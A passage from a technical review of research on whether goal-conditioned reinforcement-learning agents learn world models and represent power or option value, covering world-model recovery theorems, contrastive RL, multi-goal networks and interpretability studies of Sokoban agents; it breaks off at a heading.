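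The experiment provides limited evidence about neural networks because its agents built an explicit table of transition probabilities from their experience and planned with it. The method did not use the table, but the agents already had an explicit model for it to recover. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from imperfect behaviour, but not whether a network trained by trial and error would be competent enough for the method to work.

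### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and many can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases. For an agent that chooses partly at random, the experimenter checks which of the two first actions it is more likely to take. The failure rate must now be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the experimenter learns nothing from its choice. The bound is also looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 for 25 pulls and 0.08 for 100.

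The extension to hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible. It may even achieve a goal without noticing. It only has to know which option is more likely to come true. If the goals referred to its observations, an agent that always sees the same thing could be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. The theorem therefore tests whether an agent knows the odds of single steps, and is of little use for judging whether it can find its way around.

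Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act randomly. Questions that compare a run of successes with a run of failures, like those in the experiment, recover each probability with an error that shrinks about as fast as (log n)/n.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with competence on average, which helps explain why the experiment worked despite the complete failures. Under this weaker requirement, part of the error the guarantee allows doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. If an agent falls short of the best possible success by 10% on average, the guarantee allows an average error of more than 0.1, however deep the goals are.

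For hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about what the agent will observe. A simple bet on whether something will happen reveals only which side of 50% its probability is on. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bet in every case. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds solves this problem. If the agent prefers the event to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, it must put the event's probability between 70% and 80%.

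### Agents that are good at some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally reliable across all goals. They consider deterministic agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some goal, possibly a very deep one. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to get through each stage has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of getting through 500 stages in a row.

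This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it undermines the implication that an agent with any failure rate below 1 reveals an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. As the goals get deeper, an imperfect agent of this kind eventually stops meeting the theorem's condition.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time instead. They ask the agent either-or questions about a transition and accept the answer only if it is consistent with the true probability. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to find the pen and write on the paper. The check requires the true probability, or a good estimate from another source,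 so it can confirm what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't replace a map of an unfamiliar one.

They also prove that this outside information is hard to do without. When an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can invent a false environment in which the same behaviour would be competent, so someone who sees only the behaviour can't tell an incompetent agent in the real environment from a competent one in the invented environment.

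### From transition probabilities to power

Once an analyst has the transition probabilities, she can choose any goal distribution, compute the best policy for each goal and average the results. This gives the POWER of every state for a perfect agent, even for goals the network never trained on. She can also calculate empowerment from the same probabilities. Power can therefore be recovered from the policy in principle, but the network supplies only facts about single steps, and the analyst does all the planning and averaging.

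Small errors in the table can compound over a route. If a route takes ten moves that each work 90% of the time, the whole route works 35% of the time. With δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the theorem allows an error of about 0.03 in each probability, so the analyst's estimate for the route could be anywhere from 24% to 49%. That range is wide enough to change which of two states appears to have more power. Lu and colleagues' objection adds to the problem, because an agent may be badly wrong about the one door that connects two halves of a building.

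The theorem also leaves out the cases where power varies most, such as the dead ends in the six-state maze. It assumes that an agent can always get back, so a perfect agent with no deadline can reach every state from every other with certainty. All states therefore have equal power for goals without deadlines, and differences appear only when the analyst takes time into account. The either-or questions also require repeating a move 100 times, which is impossible if the move can't be undone. Nayebi's lotteries may be more useful here, because each bet needs only one attempt.

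A world model that can be recovered from an agent's policy may still not be encoded in its activations for any one question. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations, but this argument covers only the activations for all the questions taken together. Suppose an agent stores a list with an answer to every question, such as B for "six openings" and A for "seven". We could work out from the whole list that the gate opens about 70% of the time, but the agent looks up one answer at a time and never produces the number 0.7. A probe that reads the activations for one question might find only the answer to that question.

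Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model, for planning or anything else. The paper is titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings, but "contain" is closer than "need" to what they proved. Evidence about whether an agent uses the model has to come from inside trained networks, where researchers have tried to decode plans from activations.

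Nayebi comes closest to proving what an agent must hold internally. Suppose two corridors look identical but only one leads to the exit. If an agent bets correctly and confidently in both, its memory must differ between them. This argument applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test. An agent that always knows its goal never has to judge which state is best for goals in general. A taxi driver, for example, has to make that judgement only when choosing where to wait for the next fare with an empty taxi.

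## How goal-conditioned networks learn which states lead where

An agent that always knows its goal doesn't need to compute power, but it might still learn about power as a by-product of learning where its actions lead. Contrastive reinforcement learning is a good place to look for this, because its critic learns little besides where actions lead. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, and many later agents build on it.

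### Telling real futures from random ones

The training program takes the state s and action a from a random moment in the agent's stored experience. It makes a real pair by combining them with the state the agent reached a random number of steps later, where smaller numbers are more likely. It makes false pairs by combining the same state and action with later states from elsewhere in the data.

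Two encoder networks turn these inputs into lists of numbers, φ(s, a) for the state and action and ψ(g) for the later state g. The critic's score f(s, a, g) is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training raises the score of real pairs and lowers the score of false ones, without a hand-written reward function. Other methods add hindsight relabelling to an existing algorithm, but this critic learns from relabelling alone.

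Suppose a robot is standing in a doorway. After it steps east, 6% of its later states are at the window, while the window makes up only 2% of later states in the data as a whole. Real pairs of this kind are then three times as common as false ones. If the critic sees equal numbers of each, its best guess is that such a pair has a 75% chance of being real. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so it should be log 3, or about 1.1. In general, the best possible score is

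f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ],

where p(g | s, a) is the probability that the agent is at g after the random wait and p(g) is how common g is overall. If stepping west leads to the window only 1% of the time, its score is log 0.5, or about −0.7. The actor, trained to choose high-scoring actions, learns to step east when its goal is the window.

The stored episodes had many different goals, so, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the critic estimates how often the robot ends up at the window given what it usually does after stepping east, rather than how often it would get there if it tried. As with any fixed policy, these probabilities add up to 1 across all states, so their plain average contains no information about power.

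If the stored agent in the six-state maze went from the hub to X, Y and Z equally often, the critic's probabilities from the hub are 1/3 for each. From the dead end L, the probability is 1 for L. Both sets add up to 1, so the difference in power appears only if someone looks up the best action for each goal. At the hub, the best action makes X, Y or Z certain, so the best probabilities add up to 3, while at L they still add up to 1. An analyst could therefore recover some information about power from the critic, although the critic assumes average behaviour after the first move.

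The scores are logarithms, so averaging them over randomly drawn goals gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. The average score is highest in states where the agent's future looks most like the data as a whole. A researcher using a probe could easily mistake this for power, since a state in the middle of a maze may well have both a typical future and many options.

The contrastive training objective also somewhat resembles empowerment. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Steps at a Time* that the objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between a state-action pair and a later state. But empowerment depends on how much information an agent's choices could carry about later states. Contrastive training adjusts only the encoders, so that they capture as much as possible of the information that past behaviour did carry, averaged over all the states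 in the data.

Korniak and colleagues gave the critic more information about what would happen later by showing it several consecutive actions instead of one. This roughly doubled success rates on simulated walking and navigation tasks, with an average gain of 93%. It also helped with some fixed datasets of noisy behaviour, where a single action is a poor predictor of later events. In one set of noisy puzzle tasks, success rose from 1% to 42%. The critic became better at predicting the consequences of actions, which its objective trains it to do, but that objective does not favour states with more possible consequences.

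### The part of the score that the loss ignores

The loss described above is a series of yes-or-no questions. Many later versions use a loss called InfoNCE, which is more like a multiple-choice test. The critic gets one state-action pair and a batch of later states, and has to pick out the real one. Only the differences between scores matter here. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 for the three options give exactly the same loss as scores of 105, 102 and 101. The best score is therefore

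f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + c(s, a),

where the offset c(s, a) can be any function of the state and action. According to *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023), one can estimate the offset of a well-trained critic from its scores on many random later states.

The offset doesn't depend on the goal, so it has the form that a general power term would need. If the offset were higher for chopping wood than for walking away, the actor would lean towards chopping under every goal and appear to seek wood for its own sake. But the loss is the same whatever the offset is, so training gives no reason to expect the offset to track power. The preference for chopping could simply be left over from the network's random initialisation.

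Most implementations also remove this freedom. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an uncontrolled offset makes the scores of different actions incomparable, so contrastive methods add a term to the loss that constrains it. Engineers who want the agent to reach its goals therefore have good reason to suppress the offset that could contain a general preference. Another option is to reverse the test, so that the critic is given one later state and has to pick the state-action pair that led to it. The remaining offset then depends only on the goal, which is harmless because the actor compares actions for one goal at a time. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which introduced the benchmark behind many of the results below, combines both directions.

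The missing term does matter when a failure can end the episode, as a fall or a collision does in many robot tasks. The probabilities of the agent's future states then add up to less than 1, because the agent is no longer in any state after it fails. Li and colleagues call this total the survival mass, Z(s, a). It is the probability that the agent has not yet failed after the random wait. The value of an action for a goal is Z multiplied by the share of surviving futures that are at the goal. The contrastive loss learns only that share, because it draws its real examples from the steps before the failure.

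With γ = 0.99, a trajectory has a survival mass of about 0.10 if it ends in a fall after 10 steps and 0.99 if it continues for 500. Standard contrastive learning gives both the same weight. Li and colleagues observed simulated robots that reached the goal and immediately fell over. To correct this, they give short trajectories less weight and train a small extra network to predict Z from a single bit, which records whether the agent had failed by a randomly chosen time. The actor then maximises the critic's score plus log Z. The corrected agents spent clearly more time at the goal than the standard ones in nine of 12 navigation and walking tasks, and at least about as much in the other three.

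This extra network encodes information about survival, which helps with every goal and is on Bostrom's list of convergent means, and the actor uses it. Survival is different from power, though, because an agent stuck safely in a dead end has a survival mass of 1 and no power. The designers also had to add the log Z term by hand, because the critic's training had discarded it. Since this term is exactly the correction that the current goal requires, an agent that maximises the corrected score values survival only for the sake of that goal.

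### What the representations do in trained agents

The formulas describe a perfect critic. Several recent experiments looked at what imperfect ones learn and how the actor responds.

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue a single difficult goal from the start, with no rewards and no easier goals along the way. Such an agent has no successes to learn from at first, yet it explores widely and eventually reaches the goal. The researchers found that the actor in effect maximises a reward of its own, the similarity between the representation of each state it visits and that of the goal.

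At the start of training, all states have nearly the same representation, so every state looks like the goal. The critic then learns to tell apart the states the agent has visited. The features they share with the goal don't help with this, so training removes them, and the visited states come to look less like the goal. The agent next goes to unvisited states, which look more like the goal than the visited ones do. Once it finds the goal, training makes the states along the successful path more similar to the goal.

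Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this pattern without a neural network, in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, by storing a list of numbers for each state. Before the first success, frequently visited states were less similar to the goal than other states were, and afterwards they were more similar. When the researchers stored a single number for every pair of state and goal, learning took about 100 times as many samples. The exploration therefore depends on each state having a compact representation that training can shift relative to all the others.

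They also intervened on the representations. In a four-room maze, they gave a patch of floor in one room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured to the patch first. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it and found other routes.

These results show that an agent's behaviour is easy to misread. An agent that wanders through the whole maze before it has achieved anything goes to new places because they still resemble its one goal, though it might seem to be collecting options. The agent made detours to the patch because the patch's resemblance to the goal had been edited, though the detours fit the behavioural description of seeking something beyond what the goal requires. Training on many goals may not produce this kind of exploration. When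 Bastankhah and colleagues collected data in the four-room maze with goals drawn uniformly, the representations of frequently visited states did not move far enough from the goal, and the agent explored less effectively.

Deeper networks learn a better map of which states lead where. Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance 2- to 5-fold on robot-arm tasks, more than 20-fold in long mazes and more than 50-fold on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often improved in jumps as layers were added. In one task, a humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the target, while one with a 16-layer network walked there upright. In a maze, some humanoids with 256-layer networks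 learned to vault over a wall that blocked their way.

Wang and colleagues also compared critics in a winding maze where the agent, a four-legged robot, must first move away from the goal. (Their critic scores a pair by the distance between the two representations instead of the inner product.) The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. To find out whether depth helped only by producing better exploration, they trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. They found little benefit from depth when the agent learned entirely from a fixed dataset.

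A deep critic may thus contain a good map of the maze, but the actor normally receives the goal only as coordinates, and the straight line to them runs through the wall. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) gave the actor access to this map by encoding the agent's current position and its target with the critic's goal encoder, then giving the actor the direction and distance from the first encoding to the second. During training, the agent aimed for places it had already visited, and afterwards it aimed directly for its final goal.

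The new agents had higher success rates than standard contrastive agents on seven of nine tasks. Success rose most, from 4% to 55%, on a task where a robot arm pushes a cylinder. A standard agent with an equally large actor succeeded only 5% of the time, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. On a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, success fell from 23% to 13%.

In a U-shaped maze, distances between the new agents' goal representations had a rank correlation of 0.76 with true path lengths, compared with 0.47 for standard agents. But the two kinds of agent had almost the same average success rate in that maze over the course of training, so representing distances more accurately did not by itself make agents better at reaching goals.

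Swaminathan and colleagues then reversed the direction that trained actors received and left everything else unchanged. In a U-shaped maze with a wheeled robot, the success rate fell from 45.8% to 0.2%. This is strong evidence that the actor uses what the critic has learned about routes, but only about the route to the current goal. The experiment also did not have to find anything inside the network, because the designers had built the direction in as an input.

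The goal encoder's map also can't represent a one-way door, because the distance between two representations is the same in both directions. In the six-state maze, the hub has more power than X because the agent can go from the hub to X but not back. The critic can represent this difference because it uses separate encoders for where the agent is and where it might end up.

### One goal in, or values for every goal out

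All these networks receive the goal as an input and can use their whole computation for it. Matthews and colleagues built a network called LEO ("Learning Everything all at Once") that instead takes only the current state as input and outputs a value for every combination of action and goal. For the 512 goals of CraftaxGC, it has 512 sets of outputs, or "heads", which all draw on the same internal features. The agent uses the goal only after this computation, to choose which head's values to act on.

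This lets LEO learn about every goal from every step while running only 34% slower than a network that learns about one goal at a time. The straightforward way to get the same information, copying each step 512 times with a different goal label each time, would be 264 times slower than LEO.

Of the architectures in this section, LEO comes closest to having to compute power. Each head learns the value of its goal assuming the agent will pursue that goal as well as it can, rather than behave as it did on average. An analyst can estimate a state's power for equally likely goals with a single pass through the network, by taking the value of the best action from each of the 512 heads and averaging these values. The network doesn't compute this average itself, because each head has its own target and no output requires the average.

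The average would also be hard to interpret. In the published list, 264 of the 512 goals require the agent to be next to a particular kind of block, creature or object, with separate goals for left, right, up and down. Another 27 require it to have a certain amount of wood. If LEO's average rose when the agent picked up wood, part of the increase could come from these 27 goals, which reward wood directly. To test whether the network assigns value to wood as a means to other goals, an experimenter would have to exclude those 27 from the average.

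On the full game, LEO achieved more goals than networks that learned only about the goal they were pursuing, and more than a version with hindsight relabelling. It made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than the others on easy ones. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, an ordinary goal-conditioned agent did better than LEO.

Matthews and colleagues attribute the failures on easy goals to "late fusion", in which the goal enters the computation too late. Because LEO doesn't use the goal until the last step, it must spread its capacity across answers for all 512 goals, although the agent will use only one. A network that gets the goal at the input can ignore anything irrelevant to that goal. On this account, a representation that serves every goal somewhat lowers performance on each one, so training should favor avoiding such a representation when the network can.

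The main evidence comes from a combined system, Dual LEO, in which LEO acts as a teacher for a second network that receives the goal as an input. For example, an ordinary network of the second type never learned on its own to reach the goal of having one piece of coal. LEO learned to reach it early on, though only occasionally, and those successes gave the second network examples to learn from. The second network eventually became much better at it than LEO. Early in training on the simpler game, the second network was better at most goals with high success rates, but only LEO achieved the nine goals with the lowest success rates above zero.

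This pattern fits the late-fusion explanation, but Matthews and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from success rates and did not look for it in the network's features. LEO also differs in that it learns about each goal mostly from actions taken for other reasons, which makes its value estimates less stable. The estimates often diverged until the researchers restricted them to between 0 and 1. Some of LEO's inaccuracy on easy goals might come from this way of learning rather than from sharing features.

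Even Dual LEO mastered only part of the game. After a billion steps, one version had a success rate of 96% for five pieces of wood, 87% for a stone pickaxe and 57% for one piece of coal, but 0% for an iron pickaxe. The rate was at or near zero for hundreds of goals. An average over its heads would therefore barely reflect whether a state makes iron tools easier to reach.

Matthews and colleagues also varied the number of goals by training on random subsets. The ordinary agent's average success fell steadily as the number of goals grew, while LEO's levelled off beyond about 150. However, agents learned the stone pickaxe goal more easily when they had more goals, probably because goals such as gathering wood and stone brought them closer to it. Training on many goals can thus teach an agent useful intermediate steps by including them among its goals, without the network having to learn that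 they are useful for anything else.

### Why random rewards teach layout

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens when one set of features has to support a very large number of predictions. The network in the analysis learns K features for each state and estimates every value as a weighted sum of them. It has many auxiliary goals, each with a random reward for every state, and predicts the return for each goal under a single fixed policy π.

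Write P for the table of probabilities that the agent moves from one state to another under π. The values for a reward function r are then

V = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r,

where I is the identity matrix. The expression in brackets is a table of discounted visits. Its entry for states s and s′ is the number of times the agent can expect to be at s′ if it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. Once we know this table, we can calculate the value of any reward under the policy.

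Lyle and Rowland proved that, as the number of random rewards grows without limit, the features approach random mixtures of the columns of this table. The environment's dynamics and the policy therefore determine which features the network learns. With far fewer features than states, the network can't store the whole table, so it does best on unknown rewards by keeping the table's strongest patterns. In a maze, these tend to be broad, such as which side of a wall the agent is on.

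Such features describe the layout of states. Because the policy is fixed, every row of the table has the same sum, so the average contains no information about power even before the network learns anything.

Training a network to predict returns under several policies doesn't make its features represent power, at least in the version that Lyle and Rowland analysed. The features develop as though there were only one policy, the average of them all, unless the designers initialise each policy's weights in a separate part of the feature space. Goal-conditioned agents follow a different policy for each goal, but if their shared features respond only to the average of those policies, the features will again represent the environment's layout rather than power.

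A probe for power might still succeed on such features, because power depends on layout and the probe could calculate it from which room the agent is in and how far it is from the door. The probe, rather than the network, would then be doing the calculation. A more informative experiment would compare the network with one trained to predict random rewards under a fixed policy in the same environment. If a probe did equally well on both, its success would not be evidence that training on many goals had taught the network anything about power.

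The theorem assumes that the weights that turn features into predictions stay fixed at random values, and that the number of predictions is infinite. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small four-room maze, one feature at first resembled a smooth pattern, as the theory predicts, but later became jagged, which it does not predict. LEO is even further from these assumptions because its weights change, it has only 512 goals, and each head learns about its own best policy. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that LEO's features contain more than layout.

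The general idea has some practical support. Lyle and Rowland added random rewards as auxiliary goals to an agent that plays Atari games. This helped most in games whose own rewards were rare, notably Montezuma's Revenge, although it made learning unstable in Seaquest. They also found, on a simple chain of states, that features learned under one policy were worse at expressing the values of later, better policies the more those policies differed from the first.

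### Goals that the network never trained on

LEO can't be given a new goal after training, because it has no head for that goal. A network with a goal input can accept any goal its input can describe, and its performance on new goals is some evidence of what its features have in common across goals.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a U-shaped maze. They trained four-legged robots only on goals at most 3 units from their starting point, then gave them goals on the other side of the wall, up to 6 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest of these, 4 units from the start. Networks with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the most distant goal. The deeper networks had evidently combined short trips into longer ones. This takes more than interpolating between neighbouring goals, which could explain the results of Schaul and colleagues' easier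 test. However, it requires only a map of which places connect to which.

Swaminathan and colleagues' agents also had to generalise, because they learned from states they had reached and then aimed directly for the final goal. The researchers compared the action an agent took for a distant goal with the action it took for the midpoint of the shortest route there. The two should agree if the network has learned how routes fit together. Agreement averaged 0.79 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For an equally distant target off the route, it averaged −0.07, so the agents had again learned something about routes that applied to many goals.

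Other evidence suggests that transfer is limited to states the agent knows well. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ViSA* that a contrastive critic is accurate mainly for goals the agent often visits, because it trains on visited states as goals. States that take several steps in a particular order to reach are rare in the data, so the critic estimates their values badly. The researchers improved these estimates by generating extra examples from later in the same episodes. The bias is a problem for representing power because the rare states may be the ones that open up the most new options.

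Successor features are designed for transfer to new goals. They extend the table of discounted visits by recording how much of each feature, such as wood or distance travelled, the agent can expect to encounter under a given policy. Multiplying each total by how much a new goal rewards that feature, then adding the results, gives the value of following that policy for the new goal, without further training. This value reflects the agent's options only if the agent stores several policies and can choose the best one for the new goal.

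Another recent method represents a goal by how long it takes to get there from other states. Swaminathan and colleagues say this improves agents that learn from fixed datasets. In Schaul and colleagues' table, where rows are states and columns are goals, the method uses each column to describe a goal. A representation of power would have to summarise each row instead. Good descriptions of goals help an agent with goals it has never seen, but the agent can use them without comparing how well placed it is in different states.

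A critic would have to summarise a state's value across goals itself if its input didn't specify the exact goal. Suppose the goal input in the crafting game said only "make a tool", and the game then chose the tool at random. A critic trained to minimise squared error would do best to output the current state's average value over all the tools, which is the state's power for that set of goals. In the maze experiments above, the input always gives the target's exact coordinates, so the critic never has to take this average.

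## What has been found inside trained game-playing agents

An agent that knows its goal does not need to average over goals, but its network might do so anyway, and finding out requires looking inside trained networks. Researchers have looked most closely at agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. An agent playing Sokoban therefore has a strong reason to keep track of lost options.

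Sokoban agents always have the same goal, to cover every target, although the targets' positions vary by level. They are therefore poor evidence about what training on many goals adds, but more useful for learning how to establish that a network represents something and uses it.

### Reading plans from a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its designers gave it neither a model of the game's rules nor a search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not been trained on.

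Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent plans square by square, so they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question and had 160 parameters, which left them little capacity to compute a plan themselves.

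For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, and averaged it over the five answers. In the second layer, the probes scored about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's own steps. Baseline probes that received only the raw contents of the same square, such as a wall, box or target, scored about 0.25 and 0.23.

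The baseline did so badly partly because it covered so little of the board. When both kinds of probe covered a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline's score for box pushes rose to 0.52, while the score for the probe on the network's activations rose only to 0.95. The gap was still large, but much smaller than before. A baseline for power would need to cover the whole board, since power can depend on a door at the other end of it.

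Researchers can also use probes to reject a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than their baselines.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses its plans by building 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short route, which it normally takes, or a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the activations for the first square of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, the researchers tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared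 with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

### Good predictions with little effect

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a similar network. They used difficult levels from a standard collection instead of hand-made levels with two obvious routes. They also probed for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. For each probe, they edited the activations to change the probe's output, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

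| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, on average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure for box directions counts a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Even by this generous standard, only edits based on the box-direction probe had a strong effect. The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but editing the information it detected almost never changed which box the agent moved. A probe for power with an F1 of 0.74 might likewise detect information that the agent doesn't use.

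Differences between the tests may explain why the result for the agent's own direction was weak, while Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's route nearly always worked. They edited every square of the short route, at every step, in levels where the agent first had a long walk without any boxes to push. Later work on the network from the 2024 study found that the plan for the agent's own movements matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the harder test included steps when it was.

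*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the later work, found a simpler way to read the plan. In each of the network's three layers, the 32 numbers per square form 32 grids, or channels, for a total of 96. The researchers could read planned movements directly from 59 of them. In a "box down" channel, for instance, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time and edits to the agent channels 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits using the earlier probes. Those probes had also drawn on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

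So when an edit has no effect, the network may still use the property, because the probe may have found a version the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what the 59 channels had stored from one step to the next, and the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the memory of the other 37 channels.

### How the network builds a plan

The 2025 paper also explains how the network forms its plans. The network starts by marking squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, more readily in straight lines than around turns. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along the path and erase it, which allows a different path to grow. If two paths for the same box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each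 other until only the stronger path remains. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same main components.

The agent usually takes the shortest path, although the network doesn't seem to compare lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level where one path from the box to the target had 13 squares and the other had 7. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving out two squares from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left out three squares from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network tends to choose the path that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one.

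An agent might similarly seem to prefer power without representing it. It might often pass through well-connected places because paths through them connect sooner, even if nothing in its network measures how well connected a place is. A probe for power might even succeed, because the half-built paths in the network would be denser around such places.

### Has anyone decoded dead ends?

Sokoban agents must avoid unsolvable positions, so one might expect their networks to represent which positions are unsolvable. The best evidence on how the agents avoid these positions comes from another set of levels by Bush and colleagues. In these levels, a box sits right beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and the corridor has another box and another target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the target beside it looks like progress, but it seals the corridor.

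The agent failed all 200 of these levels when it had to move at once, but solved the vast majority when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which let the network run for longer. In a similar set, it needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, but three to solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 14. The probes showed a planned path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent changed its first push once this path reached the entrance. Editing the network so that it planned to step into the corridor also let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

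The agent therefore seems to avoid this trap because it finds a plan that requires the entrance. It may not represent sealing a corridor as harmful in general. The timing doesn't prove this explanation, because a warning signal about a blocked corridor might also take longer to spread through the network when the corridor is long.

Other hints of dead-end detection are all ambiguous. In the 2024 study, edits to box directions seemed to work only when they didn't lead to simple deadlocks, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the other edits may have failed because they contradicted the rest of the plan, which had not been edited. They also observed that the agent walks in circles once a level has become unsolvable. It might have detected the dead end, or it might have no complete plan to follow. The critic's estimate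 probably comes from counting the squares that the agent is going to step on, so the critic is not an obvious place to look for a warning.

In an older study, *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022) examined a network's outputs rather than its activations. They trained the network on solutions from a conventional Sokoban solver. One output predicted the next move and the other estimated the remaining distance to the solution. They checked how often each output favoured the correct move over every move that led to a dead end. On new levels, the move output succeeded 81% of the time and the distance output only 38%. Guessing would succeed between 25% and 50% of the time, depending on how many of the four moves led to a dead end. The distance output had trained only on positions along successful solutions, so it never had to learn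 to recognise dead ends. An agent that learns mostly from successes could have the same gap in its representation of power.

Current agents that play puzzles through a computer screen also fail to keep their options open. In one game in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents had to move screws between a few free holes. When only one free hole was left, three quarters of their moves filled it, which immediately lost the level.

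In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) labelled millions of simulated robot states by whether the robot could still recover from them. They point out that a common shortcut, training a classifier to tell whether two successive states are in the right order, misses some unrecoverable states. Once an object has come to rest on the floor out of reach, successive states are identical, just as they are for an object resting harmlessly on the table. They also report predicting recoverability accurately, but this doesn't show that an agent's own network contains this information or that the agent uses it.

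A network could detect every unsolvable position without representing power, because it would only need to represent whether the current level can still be solved, not how many other goals remain possible. For example, a box in a corner can never move again, which reduces what the player can do for most arrangements of targets, but if the corner is a target in the current level, the box is already in the right place.

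### Networks that solve mazes or pursue many goals

According to the related-work survey in Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), several groups have looked inside maze-solving networks and found representations of the maze's state and other game-specific concepts, but did not work out the algorithms the networks had learned. Research on chess networks has found evidence that they look a few moves ahead. Maps and plans are both useful for computing power, but neither contains the average over goals.

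The strongest interventions on agents trained on many goals are still those on contrastive agents. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, and Swaminathan and colleagues reversed the direction that the actor received. Both interventions changed how the agent travelled to a particular goal. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) is more closely related to power because it studies the representations of agents that maximise empowerment, but the designers of those agents chose power as the objective.

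A limited search found no study that decodes a goal-independent measure of options or control from a trained agent and shows that the agent uses it. Such a measure may not exist, or nobody may have run the right experiment.

### A direct test

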